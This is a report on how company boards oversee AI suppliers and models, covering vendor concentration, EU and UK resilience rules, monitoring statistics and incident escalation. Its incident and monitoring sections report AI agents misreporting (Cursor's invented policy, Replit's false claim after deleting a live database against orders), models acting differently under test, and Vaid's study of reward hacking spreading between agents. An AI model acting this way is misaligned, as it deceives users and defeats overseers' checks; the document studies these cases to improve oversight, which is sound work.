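In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US government caused a much larger loss of access. The Department of War, as the Defense Department is now called, wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out.

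The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how agencies responded to the president's order. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, moved the same day to suspend every Anthropic model on its shared AI platform, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. On 2 March, three days after the order, the health department told its employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An inventory listing each system's underlying model would have shown them the dependencies before the order.

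Private companies were less sure what they had to do. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later took a much narrower position in court, saying that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, on the law firm Wiley's website. A contractor that removed Claude from its whole business in March did more than this required, but it could not have known that at the time.

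The courts have not settled the matter. In August Judge Rita Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, and set aside one of the two legal orders labelling it a supply-chain risk. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other order by two votes to one on 25 September, while Lin's ruling stayed in effect. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every use of Claude by every main contractor, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October and that the case was still open in November. Lawyers quoted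 in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advise contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely.

Poor performance did not cause the break. Lin noted one incident in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, but nothing showed that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed it. A contractor that monitored only Claude's accuracy and reliability would have missed the warning in newspapers, which had been reporting the disagreement since January.

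### An index of concentration

Economists measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares. Squaring gives large shares extra weight. A company can use the same index to measure its vendor concentration, which ranges from close to 0 for a great many tiny suppliers to 10,000 for a single one.

Suppose five vendors handle 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10% of a company's AI-dependent work. The squares of these shares (900, 625, 400, 225 and 100) add up to 2,250. The company then asks its vendors what they run on, and learns that those with 30, 20 and 15% all resell the same model. Measured by model, the shares are 65, 25 and 10%. The models with 65 and 25% run on the same cloud.

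| Level | Shares (%) | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors | 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 | 2,250 | 4.4 |
| Underlying models | 65, 25, 10 | 4,950 | 2.0 |
| Clouds | 90, 10 | 8,200 | 1.2 |

The last column divides 10,000 by the index to give a figure that directors can interpret more easily. The company pays five vendors, but it is about as concentrated as a company with two equal model suppliers and hardly more than one cloud provider.

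American competition authorities' threshold for a highly concentrated market, a Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 1,800, is not useful for judging a company's dependence on its AI suppliers. A company that relied equally on five suppliers would score 2,000, and few companies would want to manage more than five just to lower the number.

### What the index misses

Above all, the index does not measure how quickly the company could replace each system. For the same five vendors, the table adds what each one does, how long the company could cope without it, and how long replacing it would take.

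| Job | Share | Model and cloud | Longest tolerable interruption | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing copy | 30% | Model A, cloud X | 28 days | 7 days |
| Customer service | 25% | Model B, cloud X | 2 days | 21 days |
| Writing software | 20% | Model A, cloud X | 14 days | 2 days |
| Searching contracts | 15% | Model A, cloud X | 21 days | 14 days |
| Fraud checks on payments | 10% | Model C, cloud Y | 2 hours | 120 days |

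The fraud checker is the most dangerous dependency, although it adds only 100 points to the index at every level. Without it, the company would have to stop taking payments after two hours, and a replacement would take four months. The customer-service tool is also a problem, but the other three jobs could each move to a new supplier in time.

That changes if model A disappears and one team has to move all three jobs, one after another. The work takes 23 days, and the team meets every deadline only if it moves software first, then contracts, then marketing. If it started with marketing because that was the largest job, it would miss one of the other deadlines.

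The cloud has the highest index but may be the smallest concern, because cloud outages usually last hours. Every job on cloud X could survive a repeat of the 15-hour AWS failure, but an outage of that length on cloud Y would stop payments.

The result also depends on what the shares measure. They might be shares of tasks, but if the company measured revenue at risk, the fraud checker could account for most of the total. A board gets more use from a list of systems that would take longer to replace than the company can wait. The index can still show how several vendors may amount to a single supplier.

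The replacement times are only estimates, and the people who chose a supplier may underestimate how long it would take to replace. A company can test an estimate by switching a small share of the work to an alternative and measuring how long it takes to get acceptable results.

### How concentrated AI supply is

Public data on dependence on AI suppliers is incomplete. In a 2024 survey of 118 financial firms by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, outside suppliers provided a third of the firms' AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. The three most frequently named suppliers accounted for 73% of mentions of cloud providers, 44% of mentions of model providers and 33% of mentions of data providers.

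These percentages measure how often firms named a supplier, not how much work its systems did. General-purpose models accounted for only 17% of the uses, so the 44% shows little about dependence on OpenAI or Anthropic. The survey is also two years old and may understate concentration in underlying models, since a firm that buys software from a reseller might not know or report which model it uses.

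The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI. A European Central Bank paper of 18 November 2026 warned that financial firms could face the same AI risks even when they use the technology for different tasks, and called for better data on AI use (reported in EconoTimes, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*, 2026). Regulators know more about technology failures. Outside suppliers caused a third of those covered in the first annual report under the EU's resilience law (Walker, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, 2026).

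### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

That law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial companies in the EU since January 2025. It makes a company's management body, usually its board, ultimately responsible for technology risk. Directors must approve the policy on outside technology suppliers, review it periodically and keep their own knowledge up to date. Subject to national law, authorities can penalise individual directors responsible for a breach, and DORA does not require bad faith. Delaware directors would face no comparable penalty for neglecting a supplier.

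The company must keep a register of all its contracts for technology services, mark those that support critical or important functions, and record the subcontractors those functions effectively depend on. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains that the law counts cloud computing, software and data analytics as technology services, so access to an AI model over the internet will normally belong in the register.

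Before signing a contract for an important function, the company must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the company already depends on that supplier or closely connected ones. DORA sets no maximum concentration index or supplier share. The company must also document an exit plan for each such contract, review it and test it sufficiently. The plan must cover moving the work and data elsewhere without disrupting the business, including if the supplier fails or its service deteriorates.

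DORA also lets EU authorities oversee critical suppliers directly. In November 2025 they named the first 19, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft but not Cloudflare, whose outage happened on the day the list came out. The authorities used the companies' registers to help choose the suppliers, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes, and considered how easily customers could switch.

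Each critical supplier has a lead overseer that can demand information, inspect the supplier and issue recommendations. It can fine a supplier for refusing to cooperate with its inquiries, but not for declining to follow a recommendation. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control regulators will have over the cloud companies.

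OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. Officials said at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 that specialist AI developers were likely to qualify in future but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Some AI companies have apparently shown interest in joining. For now, DORA affects these developers mainly through their customers, who must list their contracts with the developers and plan how to exit them.

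### The UK's critical third parties

Britain's regime works similarly but covers fewer suppliers. The Treasury decides which ones are critical to the financial system, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA jointly oversee them. Oversight begins on 13 July 2026 with the first four, the British or European arms of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. They must manage risks to their critical services and communicate openly with regulators and customers during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

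Regulators can collect information from these suppliers and make and enforce rules for them. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* states that this oversight covers only important services for the financial sector. Banks and insurers remain responsible for checking their own suppliers and making contingency plans.

No specialist AI developer is on the British list either. Google and Microsoft sell access to AI models through their clouds, so the regime may cover some of those sales where they form part of a critical service. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee has said the government may need to add particular AI companies as their use in finance grows. HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP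 regime* says the Treasury expects to add suppliers but keep the total small.

### The American banking guidance on vendors

SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's model risk guidance, has a short section on vendor products. A bank should validate any model it buys, itself or through outside experts, even if the vendor keeps the code, data or method secret. The bank should also understand the model's design, development data and performance, keep comparing the model's results with actual outcomes, and justify any adjustments it makes to suit its own business.

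SR 26-2's vendor section does not cover what a bank should do if the vendor withdraws the model. The 2011 guidance it replaced advised banks to make contingency plans for that. This omission may matter little, because the agencies issued separate guidance on third parties in 2023 that covered ending a supplier relationship. But because SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, its vendor section does not apply to a bank's use of Claude or GPT. It also puts no duties on the companies that make the models.

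Most companies outside finance have even less guidance. For example, a clothing retailer that runs its business on one AI model falls under none of these three regimes.

### Remedies and what they cost

A company might decide what protection is worth buying by estimating the losses it would prevent. In the customer-service example, the company can go 2 days without the tool but needs 21 to replace it, so losing the supplier would cause 19 days of damage. At $200,000 a day, that is $3.8 million. If a second supplier on standby cut the replacement time to 3 days, the damage would last only one day, and the company would save $3.6 million each time it lost its main supplier.

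If the chance of that is 5% a year, the standby is worth about $180,000 a year. The company should buy it for $120,000 but not for $300,000. Nobody can estimate the chance with much confidence, but a rough estimate is enough. At $300,000, the directors only need to judge whether the chance is above one in twelve, which would make the standby worthwhile.

Much of the cost of a second supplier comes from keeping it ready. A backup that nobody has tried for a year may not work when the company needs it. Instructions written for one model may work badly on another, so staff have to adapt them and retest whenever either model changes. The second supplier also needs its own security review, and it should use a different cloud provider from the first if the company wants protection from cloud outages.

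An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters for others to download. A company that keeps its own copy does not have to worry that the developer will withdraw the model, change it or raise the price. But the company has to arrange things a commercial supplier would otherwise provide, including computers, security and safeguards. If it rents the computers from its usual cloud provider, it still depends on that provider. A backup open-weight model does not have to match the company's main model. In customer service, for example, it could answer common questions and send the rest to staff.

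Manual work is the simplest fallback where volumes are low, but it requires keeping enough people who know how to do the job and letting them practise. The company could not use it for the fraud checks, because nobody can examine thousands of payments an hour by hand. A few fixed rules, such as refusing any payment above $500 from a new customer, could allow the company to keep taking payments while it looked for a replacement. It would lose some legitimate sales, but far fewer than if it took no payments.

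A customer with bargaining power can easily negotiate contract terms. The most useful is probably advance notice of withdrawals and major changes. In 2025, Anthropic's policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. That would be plenty of time to replace the customer-service tool, but only half the time needed to replace the fraud checker. A company that buys through a reseller should require the reseller to pass the notice on.

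A right to audit matters less to a small customer, which may lack the staff to use it. DORA lets financial companies share the cost by auditing a supplier together. Compensation for outages seldom helps much, because contracts often limit it to a credit against the next bill. A contract cannot override a government order, but it can require the supplier to help the customer leave. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered the Department of War that kind of help during their negotiations.

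An exit plan should name the replacement and the person who decides when to switch. The company should keep its own copies of its instructions, test cases and records of past work, because it will need them to set up and check another model. If a supplier has trained a model for the company on the company's data, the company may be unable to take that model with it when it leaves, so the plan should allow time to repeat the training.

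### When both models fail alike

A second supplier gives little protection against mistakes that both suppliers' models make. Developers train their models on much of the same text, using similar methods. In 2025 Elliot Kim, Nikhil Garg and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models tended to make especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

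A serious objection to using one model to check another's work is that both may make the same mistake. If both misread the same clause in an insurance policy, their agreement will make the misreading look more reliable. It is safer to use checks that work differently, such as a person reading a sample of decisions or a fixed rule that catches impossible answers.

The objection is much weaker for the failures described at the start of this section. Claude was still available after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5, and agencies could still use other developers' models after the president's order against Anthropic. A second supplier can keep a system running in such cases, but the company still has to test whether the new model's answers are right. A lender that drops a scoring model because it discriminates should run the same fairness tests on the replacement before using it, particularly if the replacement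 was trained on the same loan records.

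## Detecting misbehaviour and getting it to the board

Testing a model before use will not catch faults that depend on conditions the test did not include. Between 18 and 20 August 2026, for example, the fictional travel insurer's baggage agent refused 212 valid claims because an airline had changed the format of its reports. The directors learned of it in October, from one line in their quarterly summary.

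### One fault from first output to boardroom

The agent decides about 400 claims a day and normally refuses 12% of them. On Tuesday 18 August, the airline moved bag delivery times to a different data field. When the agent found the old field empty, it treated the bag as having arrived on time and refused the claim.

| Step | What happened | Who acted | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First output | Tuesday morning: agent refuses a valid claim | Nobody | The customer may accept the refusal and never complain |
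| Logging | Software saves the decision | Engineers, who chose what to save | The airline's report, if the log keeps only what the agent wrote |
| Review | Tuesday evening: ten random decisions include two wrong refusals | Claims handler | The pattern, if the handler corrects both and tells nobody |
| Alert | Wednesday, 9:00: refusals have risen to almost a third | Monitoring software, which emails an analyst | The alert itself, among dozens of others |
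| Triage | Analyst suspects holiday fraud; on Thursday a customer sends proof of the delay | Analyst, then head of travel claims | A day, and the question of whether the refusals are illegal |
| Containment | Thursday, 15:00: agent loses access to payments and email | Duty manager | Evidence, if somebody edits the agent's instructions before copying them |
| Root cause | Engineers find the moved field and recheck every decision since Tuesday | Engineers and claims staff | The design flaw behind the fault |
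| Report | October: directors read that the agent refused 212 claims and the insurer paid them | Head of travel claims and risk chief | The 30 hours between the alert and the shutdown |

The two wrong refusals that the claims handler saw in ten decisions were stronger evidence of a fault than they seemed. The agent wrongly refuses about 3.5% of claims even when it is working normally, so one mistake would have meant little. A handler who knew that two would happen by chance on only about one evening in twenty would have called somebody.

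Stopping the agent also created a backlog that grew by about 240 claims a day, because staff could handle only 160 a day. The insurer could limit the backlog by restarting the agent for other airlines as soon as engineers confirmed that those airlines' reports were unaffected.

The new format triggered the fault, but the underlying flaw was that the agent refused claims with missing information instead of passing them to a person. If engineers only teach it the new format, the fault will recur the next time an airline redesigns a form.

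The board's summary is accurate but leaves out the late shutdown. It also mentions that, seven weeks after the event, lawyers are still checking whether the insurer must notify regulators. A director should ask about both.

### Three failures at companies that use AI

In three well-documented cases from 2025, a person noticed the fault before any monitoring system did.

In April, the coding tool Cursor began logging some users out when they switched devices. One of them emailed customer support, and an AI agent signing itself "Sam" replied, falsely, that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. The user posted the reply on Reddit, where others said they were cancelling. Staff corrected the claim there within hours, and a co-founder apologised and promised to label AI replies. Customers understood the problem before the company did, even though the company had the false email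 in its own records.

An AI agent's own account of an incident is a poor basis for deciding how to respond. In July, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a business community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it to change nothing. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Replit's chief executive apologised within days and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones.

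The slowest correction was at Deloitte Australia. In July the government published a report for which it was paying the firm about A$440,000. In August Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to research that did not exist and alerted the press. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Both the firm and the government had missed the errors in their reviews. In October Deloitte agreed to repay part of the fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a GPT-4o model.

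It isn't publicly known when directors heard about any of these failures. The cases suggest that a company should monitor what customers post online and send what it finds to the same triage team that handles complaints and technical alerts.

### How many outputs to review

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer once in every 1,000. The chance that a random answer is harmless is 0.999, and the chance that *n* random answers are all harmless is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, that figure has to fall to 5%:

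*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 3,000

This assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful answer they read. If they catch only 60%, each answer has a 0.06% chance of revealing a fault, and they need to read about 5,000. At two minutes each, that takes 167 hours.

Even when reviewers find no faults in *n* random outputs, the true fault rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. If a manager reports that staff checked 300 random chatbot answers and found nothing wrong, the board can rule out only rates above about 1%. If the chatbot gives two million answers a year, as many as 20,000 could be harmful, or about 33,000 if reviewers miss 40% of faults.

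Review also takes time, and the faults continue in the meantime. At two million answers a year and a fault rate of one in 1,000, five or six customers a day receive a harmful answer. A team that reads 100 answers a day needs a month to read 3,000, and by then about 165 customers have received a harmful answer.

### How many alarms are real

Automated monitors can check every output, but most of their alarms are usually false. If 100 of 100,000 outputs are faulty, a monitor that catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 2% of good outputs would raise 90 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones.

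| | Faulty outputs | Good outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,998 | 2,088 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 97,902 | 97,912 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 alerts, about 4%, point to real faults. An analyst who has dismissed twenty in a row will be tempted to dismiss the next one too. The monitor is still very useful, because without it staff would have to read about 90,000 random outputs, instead of 2,088, to find 90 faults.

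Making the monitor sensitive enough to catch 99% of faults would raise the share of alerts that are real only from 4.3% to 4.7%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would instead raise that share to 31% and leave only 290 alerts to read.

The ten missed faults are harder to deal with because they are among 97,912 outputs that nobody flagged. A random sample would have to include just over 25,000 of those outputs to have a 95% chance of containing at least one fault. The company can estimate the share of faults its monitor catches with less work by giving the monitor outputs with known faults, but this works only if the planted faults resemble the real ones.

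### Thresholds and trends

A board that meets every two months cannot do anything useful with 2,088 alerts or learn much from a single total. The table shows three quarterly reports on the same chatbot.

| Measure | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 300,000 | 450,000 | 600,000 |
| Random answers checked | 6,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Harmful answers found | 12 | 11 | 6 |
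| Harmful answers per 1,000 checked | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Average hours from alert to containment | 9 | 16 | 31 |

The estimated number of harmful answers from the chatbot rose from 600 to 1,200 a quarter, because use doubled while the rate of harmful answers stayed about the same. Staff found half as many harmful answers because they checked half as many answers. Directors who saw only the number found would conclude that the chatbot had become twice as safe. Managers also took more than three times as long to contain a fault.

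Directors can see from trends like these whether a problem is growing, but not when it has become unacceptable. To judge that, they need to agree on thresholds before they see the results. If the board had set a limit of 24 hours for containment, managers would have had to explain the third quarter's figure. Without a limit, managers can describe each increase as small. Boeing's managers reported a "steady" rate of wrongly stamped records for years, without an agreed limit that would have forced a discussion of whether that rate was acceptable.

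Some faults should have no acceptable rate. A single credible report that a model is rejecting applicants because of their race needs a response, even if the model performs well on average.

### When random sampling misleads

Random review is weakest against faults with a rare trigger. Suppose one small airline accounts for 0.5% of baggage claims, and the agent gets a tenth of them wrong. That is one mistake in every 2,000 claims. A random sample of 3,000 claims would include about 15 from that airline, and there would be a 22% chance that reviewers saw no mistake. If they instead read 30 claims from every airline, they would have a 96% chance of finding the fault. With fifty airlines, that means 1,500 reviews, half as many as in the random sample.

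Companies should also take extra samples after any change to a model, its instructions or the data it receives. August's wrong refusals began only after the airline changed its form, so a random sample of July's claims would have contained none of them.

Some misbehaviour is visible only when a reviewer looks at several outputs together. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recounts Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that hackers had used Claude in an espionage campaign by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks for different agents. A reviewer who saw only one of those tasks might have approved it. A review of agents' work should therefore cover the whole job, including every tool they used and every agent they started.

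Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested. The overview also reports that models sometimes ignore instructions while referring to them in their written reasoning. Reviewing real outputs is safer than relying on tests, provided the model cannot tell which outputs somebody will review. For example, an agent told in its instructions that a person checks all payments above $300 can infer that nobody checks smaller ones.

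### Cheating that spreads between agents

When agents share their work, one agent's misbehaviour can change how the others behave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this, with 20,111 agents running on six commercial models. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, wrote down each experiment's design and predictions before running it.

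The agents had to solve programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions prohibited bypassing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or stop and report the problem. Agents cheated by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Among agents who saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. One agent reasoned that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed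 acceptable".

Rejecting the cheats did not fully stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. A note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Cheating also carried over to a new problem in the same conversation: 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the difference almost disappeared (39% against 32%).

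Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. The system did not label any work as accepted. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share cheating after three rounds was 12%. Warnings worked much better before the system had labelled a cheat as accepted. In a separate experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, and 82% cheated after the same warning about a cheat labelled as accepted.

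These results may not carry over to claims handling or customer service. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about four-fifths of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

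Even so, the study is a good reason to test agents in the teams they will work in. It also shows how dashboards could mislead the board. A cheating agent passes the automated check, so the pass rate that managers report would rise as cheating spread. A company needs some checks that its agents cannot see, and Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Containment should cover the shared record as well as the agent that cheated first, although Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat stops the spread.

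### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for monitoring by deployers, monitoring by providers (the companies that sell AI systems), and reporting of serious incidents. All three concern high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, scoring people's credit, and pricing life and health insurance, as well as safety components of some regulated products. An AI agent that handles baggage claims would probably not count as high-risk.

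Article 26 of the Act (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) requires deployers to assign human oversight to competent people with the authority to do the job, monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. Banks and insurers can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial-services law.

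Under Article 72, the provider must run a monitoring system that collects performance data after sale, throughout the product's life. Much of that data has to come from deployers, so one lender's complaint records may help the provider find a fault that affects many other lenders.

A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The European Commission (2025) repeats this definition in its draft guidance. Unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool could therefore qualify even if nobody was physically hurt.

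The provider must report a serious incident to the national authority as soon as it has established a link to the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It has at most 15 days, counted from when it (or, in some cases, the deployer) learns of the incident, as activeMind.legal's *Article 73* sets out. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later investigation of the cause.

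A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duties. Under the draft guidance, the deployer takes over when the provider has not answered within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. A company should therefore find out whom to call at each provider before an incident occurs.

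In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, delayed the deployer duties in Article 26 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. This was partly because technical standards were missing. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

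| Duty | Formal starting date | Practical position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer monitoring (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Not yet in force |
| Provider monitoring after sale (Article 72) | 2 August 2026 | Probably little effect until the high-risk rules start |
| Reporting serious incidents (Article 73) | 2 August 2026 | Probably little effect until the high-risk rules start |

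The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, so they formally already apply. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Companies therefore probably do not have to file these reports yet, though the law does not say so outright. The Commission had not published its final guidance on incidents when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* appeared in July 2026. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027.

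The high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market when the rules take effect only if their design later changes significantly. A lender could therefore keep using a scoring model from 2025 without taking on the new deployer duties, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

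Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate incident duties, and OpenAI told the Commission's AI Office about its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*).

Under the Act, a large deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher. These fines fall on companies, and the Act does not make directors personally liable. It will also make some silent technical faults legally reportable.

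### A workable escalation rule

Few companies have to meet the AI Act's reporting deadlines yet, so most must set their own. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is a sensible model. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that, since 11 September 2026, makers of digital products have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a severe security incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notice. Staged deadlines let people raise the alarm before they know the cause. For similar reasons, Boeing aimed to get safety reports to directors within 24 hours.

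The travel insurer could adopt this rule for its high-risk systems:

| Trigger | Who must act, and how fast | When directors hear |
|---|---|---|
| Possible death or serious injury, or an agent acting outside its permissions | Duty manager stops the system at once | Committee chair within 24 hours, full board within 72 |
| Credible evidence that the system is breaking the law | Owner stops the affected work the same day; general counsel gives a first view within 24 hours | Committee chair within 24 hours, full board within 72 |
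| Refusals above 20% for a day, or 25 customers harmed by one fault | Owner limits or stops the system within four hours, or gives the risk chief written reasons for leaving it on | Committee chair within 72 hours |
| The same fault returns within 90 days of its repair | Risk chief takes over the repair | Next committee meeting |
| Nobody opens a serious alert within two hours | Software passes it to the duty manager | Quarterly total |

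Time limits run from the moment anyone at the company or its supplier raises the alarm, even if managers have not yet agreed on what happened. Under this rule, Wednesday's 9:00 alert would have led to a decision by 13:00. Stopping the agent then would have spared roughly 90 of the 212 customers, and the committee chair would have known by Saturday rather than in October.

The numbers are matters of judgment. A hospital would want shorter deadlines, while a company that uses AI to write advertisements could manage with fewer triggers. If the committee chair receives a call every week, either the thresholds are too low or the systems are not ready for use.

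One person on duty should be able to stop a system at any hour without asking the manager whose sales depend on it, and should face no penalty for an honest false alarm. Restarting it should need two people, such as the system's owner and the head of risk. Stopping some systems, such as fraud checks on payments, is itself dangerous, so the company should decide in advance what limited service it can run instead. The person on duty also needs a tested technical means of stopping the system, such as cancelling its access keys, because telling an agent to stop is not enough.

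The main weakness of any such rule is that staff can avoid every deadline by rating an incident as minor. Internal auditors should rerate a sample of closed incidents each quarter. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out a useful division of work for model developers: owning a risk, supporting and monitoring its management, overseeing it, and giving independent assurance. At the insurer, the head of travel claims would own the risk, the chief risk officer would monitor it, a board committee would oversee it, and internal audit would provide assurance.

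When an incident reaches the directors, the minutes should record:

- when the fault began, when anyone at the company first had evidence of it, and when the directors heard;
- how many people it affected, and how the company worked that out;
- whether the system is still running, who decided that, and why;
- whether the company may have broken the law, and any deadline for notifying regulators;
- what the directors asked, what they decided, and who must report back by what date.

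For the baggage agent, the entry might read: "The committee asked why the agent kept running for 30 hours after the alert of 19 August. The risk chief will report by 15 November on alert staffing and on whether other agents refuse claims with missing data. The general counsel will confirm by Friday whether the insurer must notify any regulator."

Minutes should record the facts and the decision separately from any legal advice, to avoid the difficulty that redaction caused Regions Bank's directors. If a separate part of the insurer's minutes records that the directors ordered the agent's shutdown on a certain date, the company can later prove this without revealing its lawyers' advice.

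## How AI developers' boards oversee their own models

The travel insurer can stop its baggage agent, but only the developer can repair the underlying model. Customers therefore depend partly on how well the developer's directors oversee that model.

At a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, the model is the product, and its misbehaviour is plausibly a central risk, as food safety was at Blue Bell. A fault also reaches every customer at once. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a million times, a retailer whose chatbot gives two million answers a year would have about two harmful answers a year, and might never notice them. A developer whose model gives a billion answers a day would be responsible for about a thousand harmful answers a day. Developers also test new models and use them in their own research, so a model can do harm before anyone buys it.

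### Who can stop a release

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic concedes that this legal form lets directors consider the public but does not make them directly accountable to it. The company therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public. The seven co-founders' company holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

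The Trust can replace directors who approve a dangerous model, but replacing them takes longer than launching a product. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that it is a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

Managers make most decisions about particular models. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. They had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 to centre the process on regular Risk Reports. A board needs to see the evidence before a launch, but it doesn't need a special veto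 because it can always overrule its chief executive.

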